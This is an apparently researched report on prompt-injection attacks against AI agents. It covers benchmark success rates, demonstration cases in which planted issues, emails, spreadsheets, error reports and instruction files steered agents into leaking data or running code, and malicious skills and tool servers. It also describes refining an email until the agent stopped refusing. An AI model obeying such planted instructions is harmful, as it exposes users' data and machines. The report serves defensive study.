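Some of the attacks used in these tests came from a public competition analyzed by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026). Contestants tried to hijack agents through planted instructions and to keep the user from noticing. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models and that no model withstood them all. The organizer, Gray Swan, sells AI security testing, but Dziemian and Lin's co-authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government institutes for AI testing.

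In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic used a benchmark that builds on the competition. The benchmark has 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks that had worked against several models. An attacker's chance of success against Opus 5 was 0.2% with one attempt and 2.0% within 15. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%. For Meta's Muse Spark, the most resistant model from another company, the chance within 15 attempts was 16.5%. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had some.

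Repeated attempts help an attacker less than they would if the attempts were independent. At 3.1% per attempt, 15 independent attempts would break GPT-5.6 Sol about 38% of the time, nearly twice the reported figure. Successes evidently cluster in certain scenarios, so an attacker who has failed several times in a difficult one will probably keep failing.

The card also reports tests against adaptive attackers, who refine their text in response to what the models do. The table gives results for two Claude models without additional safeguards. Both used extended thinking, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it acts.

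| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Model | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken at least once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding | 200 | Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
| Coding | 200 | Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 8 of 40 |
| Graphical interface | 200 | Claude Opus 5 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 |
| Graphical interface | 200 | Claude Mythos 5 | 0.82% | 4 of 14 |
| Web browser | 10 | Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 |
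| Web browser | 10 | Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 |

In the coding tests, Opus 5 failed on about half a percent of attempts but at least once in a third of the scenarios, which shows why the number of attempts matters. In the browser tests, Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards, which checks both incoming text and outgoing tool calls, reduced successful attacks on both models to zero.

How often a model follows planted instructions depends on how it is tested. Mythos 5 did slightly better than Opus 5 in coding and far worse in the browser. The figures for OpenAI's models depend just as much on who tested them. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests of instructions hidden in outside content, average attack success rates were 3.77% for Sol and 2.94% for Luna, another version of GPT-5.6. The ranking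 reversed on Anthropic's benchmark, where attackers broke Luna 43.9% of the time within 15 attempts, more than twice the rate for Sol.

The downward trend in attack success rates is clearer than their absolute level. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time at the first attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, VentureBeat gives a rate of 78.6% within 200 attempts in a graphical interface without safeguards. That equals 11 of 14 scenarios, so the test was probably about the same size as the one five months later in which attackers broke a single scenario with Opus 5. The attacks may have changed in the meantime, but that is unlikely to explain such a large improvement.

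Resistance to prompt injection has continued to improve since July. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, describes the model as similar to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it reports. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on another system card from the same month, notes better resistance in those models too. Cheaper models, which companies often use for routine jobs, are also improving. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports a marked gain for Claude Haiku 5.5.

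These tests are harsher than most real attacks in some ways. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know how their target's agent is set up, and that repeated attempts increase the chance of detection. But an attacker can post one text on a public page and wait for many agents to read it. At a success rate of 0.2%, a million readings would produce 2,000 successes. Ordinary planted text would probably do worse than that, because researchers selected the tested attacks for their strength.

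An attacker who controls an integration can more easily make repeated attempts than a stranger who sends one email. A weather server can return new text every time the agent calls it, and its description may be in the agent's context before the first call. The 15-attempt and 200-attempt figures are therefore more relevant to a hijacked weather tool than the single-attempt figures, if nobody notices the failed attempts.

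## Documented cases of instructions planted in tool content

Even non-malicious mail connectors and code-hosting servers pass on whatever strangers send or post. Between May 2025 and June 2026, security companies published six prominent cases in which such content steered a widely used agent.

Researchers carried out all six attacks as demonstrations. These show that the attacks were possible and what they could reach, but not whether criminals have used them or would find them worth the effort. That would take evidence of attempts outside tests and, ideally, of victims.

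### Code hosting

Anyone can post an issue, such as a bug report, in a public code repository. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) shows how a planted issue could expose the repository owner's private repositories through GitHub's official tool server. The researchers set up an account with several private repositories and a public one containing a small Pac-Man game. They posted the issue in the public repository, then asked an agent, Claude Desktop running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the game's open issues.

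The agent read the planted text, fetched data from the private repositories and put it into a pull request (a proposed code change) in the public repository, where anyone could see it. The pull request included the name of a private project, the account owner's salary and their plans to move to South America.

The server worked as designed. One access token covered both the public and the private repositories, so every request was valid, just as the compiler's write to the billing file was valid in Hardy's story. Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not fix the problem by patching the server. It recommended narrower permissions and a rule limiting an agent to one repository per session. The firm sells software that enforces such rules. An attentive developer could have stopped the leak at one of Claude Desktop's approval prompts, but the researchers suspect that many users choose "always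 allow", according to DevClass's *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*.

GitHub (2025) announced in August that its server would scan tool calls involving public repositories for keys and other secrets, and gave planted instructions as one reason. The scan should stop an agent from pasting an access token into a public page. It probably wouldn't have stopped this demonstration, because a salary doesn't look like a key. Nobody has reported a real theft by this route, and the demonstration exposed only the researchers' own account.

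### Three attacks by email

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching company mail and files and adding relevant passages to the model's context. The security firm Aim Labs found that one crafted email could make Copilot send data from that context to an outsider. In *EchoLeak*, a case study named after the flaw, Reddy and Gujral explain that the email got past both Microsoft's filter for planted instructions and the safeguard that removes suspicious links.

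Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot in January 2025, Microsoft finished its patch in May, and the researchers published their findings in June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reported that customers did not have to do anything to receive the fix and that there was no evidence of malicious use.

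The second email attack targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that reads sources for up to half an hour before writing a report. Users can connect it to Gmail and other services. In Radware's *ShadowLeak*, the user asks for research on the day's emails. One is from the attacker and contains instructions that a human reader might not see. The agent finds an employee's name and address in a genuine message about a new hire and sends them to the attacker's server.

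OpenAI's computers sent the data out, so the user's employer could not have caught the leak by monitoring its own network. By contrast, Radware classes EchoLeak as a leak caused by displaying attacker-controlled content, such as an image, on the user's screen.

The agent recognized the early versions of the email as suspicious and refused, and later versions worked only some of the time. The researchers kept revising the email until it worked in every repeated test, though they don't say how many tests they ran. An attacker with a test account could likewise refine the email privately and send the victim only the version that works. Radware, which sells protection for agents, reported the flaw on June 18, 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August and acknowledged it on September 3.

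By September 26, Radware had found a way around OpenAI's new restrictions, which stopped ChatGPT from adding data to web addresses. *ZombieAgent* describes how the company's researchers got data out using web addresses they had prepared in advance. Instructions in a file that the user shared could also enter ChatGPT's memory, which carries information from one chat to the next, and cause leaks in later conversations. In other demonstrations, the researchers altered a user's stored medical history and collected email addresses from the inbox so that the attacker's server could send the same message to the victim's contacts.

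OpenAI fixed these problems on December 16, almost 12 weeks after the report. It limited when the agent may open links that come from emails, according to Particle.news' *Radware's 'ZombieAgent' Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*. Both rounds of fixes therefore restricted how data could leave, but neither could guarantee that the model would ignore instructions planted in another email.

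Security companies call attacks like these "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to open the attacker's message or follow a link. The victim still has to give the agent a task that leads it to the message, but a routine request, such as a daily inbox summary, can be enough.

### A new spreadsheet extension

In May 2026, OpenAI's ChatGPT extension for Google Sheets was less than a month old and had over 185,000 downloads. It adds a sidebar where users can ask ChatGPT to work on their spreadsheets. The security company PromptArmor found that text in one imported sheet could let an attacker obtain many of the user's other workbooks.

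PromptArmor's *ChatGPT for Google Sheets Exfiltrates Workbooks* describes an attack on a user building a financial model. The user imports an outside data set, which contains instructions in white text, and asks ChatGPT to integrate it. The agent then runs a script from the attacker's server with the permissions the user granted the extension. The script copies the financial model, finds a link in it to a budgeting workbook, copies that too, and continues until it has taken 12 workbooks. Similar scripts could cover the sidebar with an imitation controlled by the attacker or open a window to collect passwords.

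The user in this test had turned off automatic edits, so ChatGPT should have needed approval before changing anything. The script ran anyway, and the sidebar's stop button didn't halt it. After the model followed the planted instructions once, the attacker had ordinary code running with broad permissions, and it no longer mattered whether the model would follow further instructions.

PromptArmor reported the flaw on May 8 and received an automated reply. It followed up twice, heard nothing more and published in late May. The demonstration used test workbooks, and PromptArmor described no theft from real users.

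### Fake error reports

Sentry is a service that collects error reports from websites and applications. A website's public code includes a key that lets any visitor's browser submit a report. The key can't be used to read data, and Sentry tells customers it is safe to publish. This advice was reasonable when only people read the reports, since a fake one would mostly waste a developer's time. Sentry's tool server now passes the same reports to coding agents that can run commands.

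Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes an attack it calls "agentjacking". The researchers submitted false errors containing what looked like Sentry's own repair advice. When a developer asked an agent to fix outstanding errors, the agent read the advice, then downloaded and ran a package that the researchers controlled. The package had the developer's permissions, which can include access to cloud keys, GitHub tokens and the addresses of private repositories.

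Muncaster (2026), in *New "Agentjacking" Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, reports that the attack succeeded 85% of the time across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Telling the agents to ignore untrusted data did not prevent it. In Anthropic's July coding tests, adaptive attackers succeeded against its models only about 0.5% of the time. The models and tests were different, so nobody can say exactly what explains the gap. It may partly be because the planted request suited the job. The developer had asked for a repair, the report contained one, and installing a package is a normal step in repairing software. By contrast, the one chain that never worked for Zhao and colleagues combined unrelated jobs.

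The researchers also tested beyond their own machines, and agents at more than 100 companies ran the test package, according to Hackread's *Agentjacking*. This case is therefore stronger evidence than the other five about agents as people really set them up. It still wasn't an attack with victims in the usual sense, because the code belonged to the researchers, who wanted to prove that it would run.

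Tenet Security also counted 2,388 "exposed" organizations, meaning those whose public Sentry keys would accept a fake report. This figure may overstate the risk, because many of them may never have connected an agent to Sentry, in which case a fake report has no agent to steer. The company sells security for AI agents and has an interest in a large number.

Sentry learned of the problem on June 3, six days before publication. It acknowledged the finding and added a filter for one specific string, according to VPNCentral's *Agentjacking Attack Can Trick AI Coding Agents Into Running Hacker-Controlled Code*. A filter that narrow stops copies of the published attack but is unlikely to stop a new one. Sentry also can't simply stop accepting error reports from strangers' browsers, because its customers need them.

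### When the tool server comes last

Coding agents look for an instruction file, often named AGENTS.md, in the folder where they start, and follow it. Developers use these files to explain how a project works. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* describes a case from October 2026 in which a malicious instruction file, disguised as engineering notes, was found in a customer's Downloads folder. The customer's agent had read the file and was about to install a package already known to be malicious when Forever Security's software blocked the installation.

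The attack came through the file, which contained instructions for the agent to add a tool server to its own configuration. That server would have given the attacker lasting access to the machine. Removing every minor integration beforehand wouldn't have protected this customer, but checking for unfamiliar tool servers afterwards might have revealed the attacker.

Unlike the six earlier cases, this one seems to have begun with a real attacker. But the agent ran none of the attacker's code, and nobody knows how the file arrived. Forever Security favors the explanation that a website saved it to the Downloads folder, since browsers can do this without asking. Its researchers showed that this works and reproduced the rest of the attack on Codex and Claude Code. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) distinguishes these tests from the customer's case.

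The company, which sells the software that blocked the attack, says about half of its customers run a coding agent inside Downloads. Those customers are companies, so one careless employee could be enough to place a large firm in that half. The company also argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because the agents are meant to follow the file.

### Which cases involve a minor integration

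The table includes the Downloads case for contrast. "Minor" refers to the channel that brought the planted text to the agent.

| Case | What carried the instructions | What the agent could reach | What left or ran | Was the channel minor? | Known harm outside tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GitHub tool server, May 2025 | A public issue | Private repositories | Project details and a salary | No, code hosting | None reported |
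| EchoLeak, June 2025 | An email | Company mail and files | Data from Copilot's context | No, mail | No evidence of misuse |
| ShadowLeak, 2025 | An email | The mailbox and the web | A name and address | No, mail | None reported |
| ZombieAgent, 2025 | An email or shared file | Connected services and stored memories | Mailbox data and chats | No, mainly mail | None confirmed |
| ChatGPT for Google Sheets, May 2026 | An imported sheet | The user's other workbooks | 12 workbooks | Arguably, a new extension | None reported |
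| Agentjacking, June 2026 | A fake error report | The developer's machine and keys | The researchers' test package | Nearly, an error monitor | No theft reported, but test code ran at real companies |
| Downloads folder, October 2026 | An instruction file | The developer's machine | Nothing, because security software intervened | Not an integration | A real attempt, blocked |

The GitHub case and the three email attacks show that planted text works, but they don't show that minor integrations are dangerous, because mail and code hosting are services people depend on. In the email attacks, the mailbox was often both the entry point and the thing worth stealing. These cases also count against the claim that minor integrations are the *weakest* entry point, because an attacker who can email the victim has little reason to look for a way in through a weather tool.

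The spreadsheet extension fits the claim better. Nobody had used it for more than a few weeks, so most users could presumably have gone back to working without it. Yet, like the office assistant on trial, it had broad permissions despite its minor role, in this case covering workbooks across the account. Those permissions were enough for the attacker, who didn't have to move to another integration.

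Of the six cases, Agentjacking best supports the claim that minor connectors can be a way into agent deployments. An error log is worth little to a thief, but any stranger can write to it, and through the agent it led to keys for far more valuable systems. However, Sentry, the error tracker involved, is a serious tool that a software team would miss during an outage. The damage also depended on the agent having permission to run commands, and a developer who blocked command-line access would have lost much less.

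None of the six cases involves anything as minor as a weather forecast. Croce and South's bank experiment is closer to the literal claim, but there the attacker controlled the server. The shortage of examples may partly reflect what researchers choose to study, because a flaw in ChatGPT or GitHub brings a security company far more attention than a flaw in a hobbyist's unit converter.

### Planted instructions on the public web

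In 2026, several teams searched for planted instructions outside tests. Most looked at web pages, which are easy to collect. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed 15,300 planted instructions on 11,700 pages, or about one page for every 100,000 addresses. Most of the instructions followed a few recurring templates, and about 70% were in parts of the page that browsers don't display, such as comments and metadata.

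Many of the instructions had purposes other than theft. Some site owners wanted to keep AI systems from copying their content or to detect automated visitors, while others tried to improve their reputation or disrupt whatever system read the page. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 controlled experiments on 13 models to estimate how often such text works. The highest compliance rate was 8%, among smaller models that received pages as plain text. Compliance was lower when the page kept its structure, probably because a model can then see that a sentence comes from a hidden comment.

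Google reached a similar view of attackers' motives in April 2026. Its researchers searched monthly archives of two to three billion pages for suspicious phrases, had a model sort the results and checked the remainder by hand. They found pranks, attempts to promote businesses and instructions meant to keep agents away. A small number of pages contained instructions to steal data or delete files, but these were crude, and the researchers saw no significant use of the advanced methods that security firms had published in 2025. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no count for it, so the growth could amount to only a few pages.

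Security vendors described much the same material in more alarming terms. Sewani, in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, analyzed ten examples from live sites for the security company Forcepoint. They included instructions to send $5,000 through PayPal and to delete files, but also one to write a poem about corn. The example that Sewani classifies as theft of a secret key also contains the word "flag", the usual term for the hidden answer in a hacking contest, so it may have been part of a puzzle. Sewani identifies no victim and no agent that obeyed.

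Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* describes the case with the clearest criminal motive, which was to make money. In December 2025, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a scam advertisement for "military glasses" whose page contained hidden text, apparently meant to persuade an automated reviewer to approve the ad. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which this method worked against an ad-checking system in use. It rates the severity of planted instructions by what the attacker wanted, because defenders have little information about which ones succeed. An instruction to empty a bank account therefore gets a high rating even if it fails on every model.

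These searches can't show that successful attacks are rare. They covered public web pages, while the demonstrations mostly used emails, issues, spreadsheets and error reports, many of which outsiders can't collect. The searches can also find planted text but can't show how any agent responded. In an attack like ShadowLeak, the victim would see nothing unusual and the victim's employer would have no record of the transfer. The companies that run the agents are better placed to look for victims, since tool calls pass through their systems.

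Demonstrations are easy to mistake for attacks. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit in their study's subtitle, which is accurate in that researchers broke a product in commercial use. Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, published by Forcepoint in August 2026, describes a laboratory test of one email summarizer with no safeguards, though the title could easily be read as reporting a crime.

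At least one public record already contains this kind of error. *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, states that data thefts occurred before OpenAI patched the flaw. Radware, which discovered ZombieAgent, reports only its own demonstrations.

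## Malicious and hijacked plugins, skills and tool servers

GitHub's tool server and the mail connectors were legitimate software that passed on a stranger's text. An attacker can also make the integration itself malicious, through its code, its written instructions or both. The attacker can publish an impostor under a familiar name, or release a harmless package and make it malicious in an update. Attackers can also take over someone else's project, or exploit a flaw in the installer so that the agent fetches different code from the code the user chose.

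Checking a package carefully before installation can expose an impostor. It protects much less in the other cases, where the package may have been safe when somebody checked it.

Ordinary software packages have all these weaknesses too. If a malicious tool server just runs code with the user's rights, any other malicious download could do the same harm. The agent matters more when the attacker has to steer it or gains access that only the agent had.

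### The email server that copied its users' mail

Companies use Postmark to send automatic emails such as invoices and password resets. Postmark's official tool server, whose code is public on GitHub, lets an agent send these emails. On September 15, 2025, a developer uploaded a copy to npm, the main public directory of JavaScript packages, under the same name, postmark-mcp. The first versions worked normally. Two days later the developer released version 1.0.16, in which one altered line sent a blind copy of every outgoing email to the developer's address.

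The security company Koi was the first to notice, when its monitoring software flagged a change in the package's behavior and its researchers found the altered line. The developer didn't answer the researchers' questions but deleted the package from npm. This stopped new downloads but left the altered server on machines that already had it. Postmark said in a statement carried by The Hacker News that it had no involvement in the package and that its own services were unaffected.

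The package is probably best classed as an impostor whose author left the malicious line out of the first few versions. Koi instead describes an honest package that turned bad, saying that a developer with a real name and a good reputation published 15 working versions and that users came to trust the tool over months. But according to the dates in The Hacker News, the altered version came only two days after the first upload. The developer could have changed their mind in that time, but a fake planned from the start seems more likely, and Postmark describes it that way.

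The Hacker News reports a total of 1,643 downloads. That figure includes downloads of the harmless early versions, repeat installations and probably downloads by automated systems that copy or scan new packages. It is a rough upper limit on the number of installations, unless companies passed the package around internally. It doesn't measure how many people sent mail through the altered version.

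Koi's estimates are much larger. It assumed that 20% of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, each at a separate organization, which gives 300 organizations. It also assumed that each organization sent 10 to 50 emails a day, for a total of 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails daily. Koi calls this guesswork, but ITPro's *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails* repeated the daily total without that warning. The package's all-time total is only slightly more than 1,500 downloads, so it can't have kept up that weekly rate for long. Koi named no victims, and neither Koi nor Postmark reported how many emails were actually copied.

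The harm came entirely from the server's code. A model using this tool would supply a recipient, a subject and a message, and the server would add the extra recipient where the model couldn't see it. Even a model that perfectly resisted planted instructions would have leaked just as much mail. An online shop's software also sends every message through an ordinary email library without checking whether something is wrong. This weakens Koi's argument that tool servers are more dangerous than other packages because an agent will use the same server hundreds of times without questioning it. The agent probably contributed mainly by creating demand for the package.

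### An infected server and another impostor

Postman, a different company from Postmark, makes software for testing the interfaces between programs. In November 2025, a worm (a malicious program that spreads by itself) infected Postman's official tool server on npm. OSV's *Malicious code in @postman/postman-mcp-server (npm)* (2025), an entry in a public database of unsafe packages, lists three infected versions. The worm stole tokens and other credentials and published them on GitHub. It also copied itself into other npm packages that the victim maintained, and it could delete the victim's personal files.

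Here an attacker had taken over a legitimate project. Checking the publisher's name would not have helped, because the package really was Postman's. The worm spread through stolen publishing credentials, so it probably arrived through those of someone who could publish for the company.

The outbreak that hit Postman's server also hit many other npm packages, including some from the automation company Zapier and from ENS Domains. The worm didn't need an agent to follow instructions or even to be running, so a developer who had refused to install any tool server could still have caught it from an ordinary package. Such an infection might do more damage if the developer keeps extra keys on the machine for an agent, as many tool servers require, but the OSV entry doesn't list what individual victims lost.

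In June 2026, someone published an npm package that impersonated the official GitHub server. The official package's name begins with a prefix that identifies its owner. The impostor used nearly the same name without the prefix, so that people who typed the short version would get the wrong package. According to OSV's *Malicious code in mcp-server-github (npm)* (2026), the impostor's code ran during installation and sent the computer's name, the current folder and some system details to an outside address.

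The theft was small and may have been an experiment. The outside address included the word "canary", which security researchers use for a harmless alarm, so whoever wrote the package may have wanted to count how many people would make the mistake. The database still classes the package as malicious and advises anyone who installed it to treat the computer as fully compromised. This is sensible, because code that can send a computer's name at installation could also have sent its keys. Again, the agent's only part was to give people a reason to look for the package.

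### The ClawHub campaign

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, and ClawHub is the marketplace for its skills. A malicious skill can attack through its written instructions, its scripts or both. Koi began auditing ClawHub in late January 2026 and found that 341 of 2,857 skills (12%) were malicious. Koi named the campaign ClawHavoc.

Publishing a skill required little more than an instruction file and a GitHub account at least a week old. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes how the attackers gave their skills names resembling popular ones and inflated download counts and ratings so the fakes would rank higher. By February 5, researchers had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts. *ASTELD* (2026) reports an intermediate count of more than 824 among over 10,700 skills, about 8%. The most active account had 677 skills according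 to one paper and 354 according to the other. These early totals came from security companies and are better evidence of a large campaign than of its exact size.

Many of the skills showed users fake error messages or requirements, along with a command that would supposedly resolve them. Users who ran the command installed Atomic Stealer, a program that steals browser passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.

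*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) examines one such skill, which claimed to provide financial data but had no financial function. Its instructions led the agent to tell the user that they needed another program, which was the malware. A fake download page could try the same trick, but people may be more willing to believe a request from their own assistant.

### Counting malicious skills

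Academic teams have since tried to count malicious skills more carefully by scanning whole marketplaces and checking the results by hand. Liu, Chen and colleagues studied two large directories other than ClawHub in *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026). They searched the skills' scripts for suspicious patterns and had a language model read the written instructions. They then ran the flagged skills in isolated environments stocked with fake keys, and two researchers reviewed the 762 that behaved suspiciously.

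In *From Instructions to Exploits*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026; not the Zhao team that tested chains of tools) describe a scanner that translates a skill's written instructions into simple program steps and links them to its scripts, so that it can trace data from one to the other. They applied it to ClawHub, ran the flagged skills in isolation and made the final decisions by hand. *MalSkills* (2026) reports a similar combination of scanning and manual review across seven marketplaces.

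| Study | Skills examined | Flagged by the scanner | Confirmed by hand | Share of flagged skills confirmed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liu and colleagues, January 2026 | 98,380 in two directories | 4,287 | 157 | 3.7% |
| Zhao, Wang and colleagues, April 2026 | 66,157 on ClawHub | 2,473 | 627 | 25% |
| *MalSkills* | Seven marketplaces | 620 | 400 | 65% |

Confirmed malicious skills made up 0.16% of the first collection and 0.95% of the second. Both figures are probably too low. Liu and colleagues rechecked a tenth of the unconfirmed candidates and judged 1.9% of them to be missed attacks, which would mean about 80 more in total. Most of the other rechecked candidates had triggers that never fired in the 60-second test. The security company Snyk found a higher share in a smaller, earlier sample. Its *Technical Report* (2026) describes 76 malicious skills confirmed by hand, or 1.9% of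 the 3,984 examined, but Snyk counted copies of the same skill separately and didn't have time to review every alarm.

A few people can change these percentages a lot. Two publishers accounted for 552 of the 627 malicious skills on ClawHub, and without them the malicious share would fall from about 1% to about 0.1%. In Liu and colleagues' collection, a single actor who imitated well-known brands was responsible for 54.1% of the malicious skills. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) likewise found that the most reliable warning sign at scale was a group of skills, supposedly by unrelated authors, that all connected to the same attacker's domain.

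Marketplaces remove malicious skills once they know about them. All 157 that Liu and colleagues reported are gone. When Zhao, Wang and colleagues checked ClawHub again in July, only 23 of their 627 were still identifiable, and ClawHub had labeled 19 of those malicious and four suspicious. But the removals may have been slow. The largest publisher in the April collection had 354 malicious skills, the same number that *ASTELD* attributes to that account in the February campaign. Either those skills stayed up for more than two months after the campaign became public, or the April collection included archived copies.

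None of these studies counts victims. Download figures can't fill the gap, because the ClawHavoc attackers inflated them.

### Why scanners raise so many false alarms

Marketplace scanners flag far more skills than people confirm as malicious. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) report in *Context Matters* that the flagged share on ClawHub reached 46.8% in March 2026. They suspected that many of these alarms arose because the scanners examined each skill in isolation. A script that reads passwords looks suspicious on its own but may be normal in a password manager project.

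The team collected 238,180 skills from three marketplaces and GitHub. It sampled 2,887 that two scanners had both flagged and had a language model compare each one with the project around it. Only 15 still looked suspicious, which is 0.52% of the flagged sample, not of all skills. The sample left out ClawHub, where the largest known campaign took place, because skills there have no surrounding GitHub project to compare. An attacker could also pass the comparison by writing a convincing project to go with a malicious skill. Two reviewers checked 18 of the flagged projects by hand and thought all of them harmless, which supports the general conclusion, though 18 is a small number.

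*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 skills. Its authors work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, which makes one of the scanners. Only 468 skills (0.69%) were flagged by all three scanners, and 81.9% of the flagged skills were flagged by just one. ClawHub's own automated review rated 206 skills malicious and 25,504 suspicious. Its ratings can't establish which scanner was right, because the review was done by a language model that had seen the scanners' results.

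Some of the disagreement is reasonable because the scanners look for different things. VirusTotal, which combines many antivirus programs, looks for known malicious files, while NVIDIA's scanner looks for instructions and permissions that could be dangerous. A skill that can delete a user's files may deserve a warning from NVIDIA's scanner even if its author is honest.

Scanners also face a trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms. *MalSkillBench* (2026) tested scanners on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills. Cisco's scanner, using a language model, caught 92.7% of the malicious skills but also flagged 1,465 of the harmless ones. VirusTotal flagged only four harmless skills but caught just 21.6% of the malicious ones.

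Even a good scanner will mostly raise false alarms when malicious skills are rare. In tests on equal numbers of malicious and harmless skills, 80.2% of the alarms from Zhao, Wang and colleagues' scanner were correct on average. On ClawHub, reviewers confirmed only a quarter of its alarms. The scanner was no less accurate there, flagging fewer than 3% of the apparently harmless skills, but those outnumbered the confirmed malicious ones by about a hundred to one. A warning is therefore a reason to look more closely at a skill, but it doesn't mean the skill is probably malware. A clean result doesn't prove much either, since *MalSkills* found 262 previously unreported malicious skills in three marketplaces that already scanned their listings.

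### Instructions that lead to code

Liu and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether malicious skills work by influencing the agent or by running code. They identified 632 malicious or dangerous features in the 157 skills they studied, with 84.2% in the written instructions and only 8.5% in scripts. This suggests that attackers mostly rely on steering the agent.

Liu and colleagues also sort the skills by strategy. The largest group, which they call "data thieves", had 110 skills (70.1%). These downloaded and ran outside code without trying to override the agent's existing instructions, and many also collected passwords and keys and sent them away. Only 16 skills (10.2%) were "agent hijackers", which tried to override those instructions but didn't run outside code. Eight did both. In most cases, then, the text was a way to get code to run, and the code could carry out the rest of the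 attack.

*From Instructions to Exploits* describes a skill for editing presentations whose instructions require a backup step and whose script uploads a file. The backup sounds sensible and many legitimate skills upload files, but together they send the user's finished presentation to a stranger's server. The skill comes from a GitHub collection whose name suggests it holds prompt injection skills, so this example may be a researcher's test rather than a real attack. It still shows why a scanner that reads only the code, or only the text, can miss an attack.

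An agent reads a skill's documentation as part of its job and can carry out the steps itself, whereas an ordinary package's documentation has no effect unless a person follows it. Attackers can therefore hide harmful behavior in plain English, where antivirus programs are unlikely to recognize it.

When a skill already contains malicious code, the attack depends much less on the agent. Liu and colleagues found a calculator skill whose script opened a connection through which an attacker could control the computer. This case fits the claim about trivial integrations much better than any of the planted-text cases, because one of the most minor kinds of integration had about as much authority as any integration could have. But a malicious calculator from an ordinary package directory could have done the same, and the attacker didn't need the agent's other integrations to reach everything on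 the machine.

### Skills that change hands

The marketplaces Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory don't store the skills they list. The user's software downloads each skill from its author's GitHub repository, so whoever controls the repository controls the skill. If the author changes their account name, someone else may be able to register the old name, recreate the repository and publish new code at the address the marketplace still lists.

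Holzbauer and colleagues found seven abandoned repositories open to this kind of takeover, which affected 121 skills. The median skill had 25 downloads, and the most popular had 2,032. The researchers reserved the old account names to prevent misuse and advised the marketplaces to store copies of skills.

*Plugin4Shell*, published by the security company AIR in September 2026, reports a much larger problem of the same kind. It summarizes earlier work in which AIR's researchers took over the repositories behind 925 skills already in use, affecting 134,000 agents. A few popular skills could account for most of those agents. AIR sells a vetted marketplace and filters for agent add-ons, so it has a commercial interest in reporting large numbers. The academic study independently confirms that the weakness exists, but not that it is as common as AIR suggests.

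AIR also says it published a malicious test skill and gained control of more than 26,000 agents. If that is right, a newcomer can attract many users without taking over anyone's project. Both figures come from AIR's own demonstrations, not from criminal attacks.

These takeovers exploit how marketplaces deliver software and don't require the model to make a mistake. Package directories that depend on outside repositories have had the same problem. Agents that find and install skills by themselves may make the problem worse, because no person is there to notice that a project has a new owner.

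### A reviewed version that wasn't the one installed

Marketplaces try to prevent malicious updates by pinning a listing to one reviewed version of a plugin, identified by a 40-character fingerprint. The agent should then install only that version. In May 2026, AIR discovered that four coding agents requested the pinned version but didn't check what they had received. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could supply different code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the reviewed version. AIR named the flaw Plugin4Shell.

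A malicious or hijacked plugin could do serious harm because of the access it has. Red Hat (2026) warns that nothing in a Claude Code plugin runs in a sandbox and that every part of it has all the user's permissions. A plugin may contain a skill that uses a command, which runs a script, which contacts a tool server. The user approves the installation once and is not asked to approve each part separately.

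AIR calls the attack "zero-click" because a person who has the plugin doesn't have to do anything further. The attacker still has to control the repository, by being a dishonest author, stealing an account or taking over an abandoned project. In its headline, AIR refers to millions of affected agents, but it seems to count everyone who used the four products. AIR notes that a marketplace could block the main form of the attack by accepting only plugins hosted on GitHub, though this wouldn't protect Google's Gemini CLI. Most of the skills that Holzbauer and colleagues collected were on GitHub. If the same is true of plugins, far fewer than millions of users had a plugin that an attacker could have swapped.

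Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' public release notes in late September.

| Agent | Vendor's response | What the public record showed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | Fixed in version 2.1.179 in June | Release notes didn't mention the fix |
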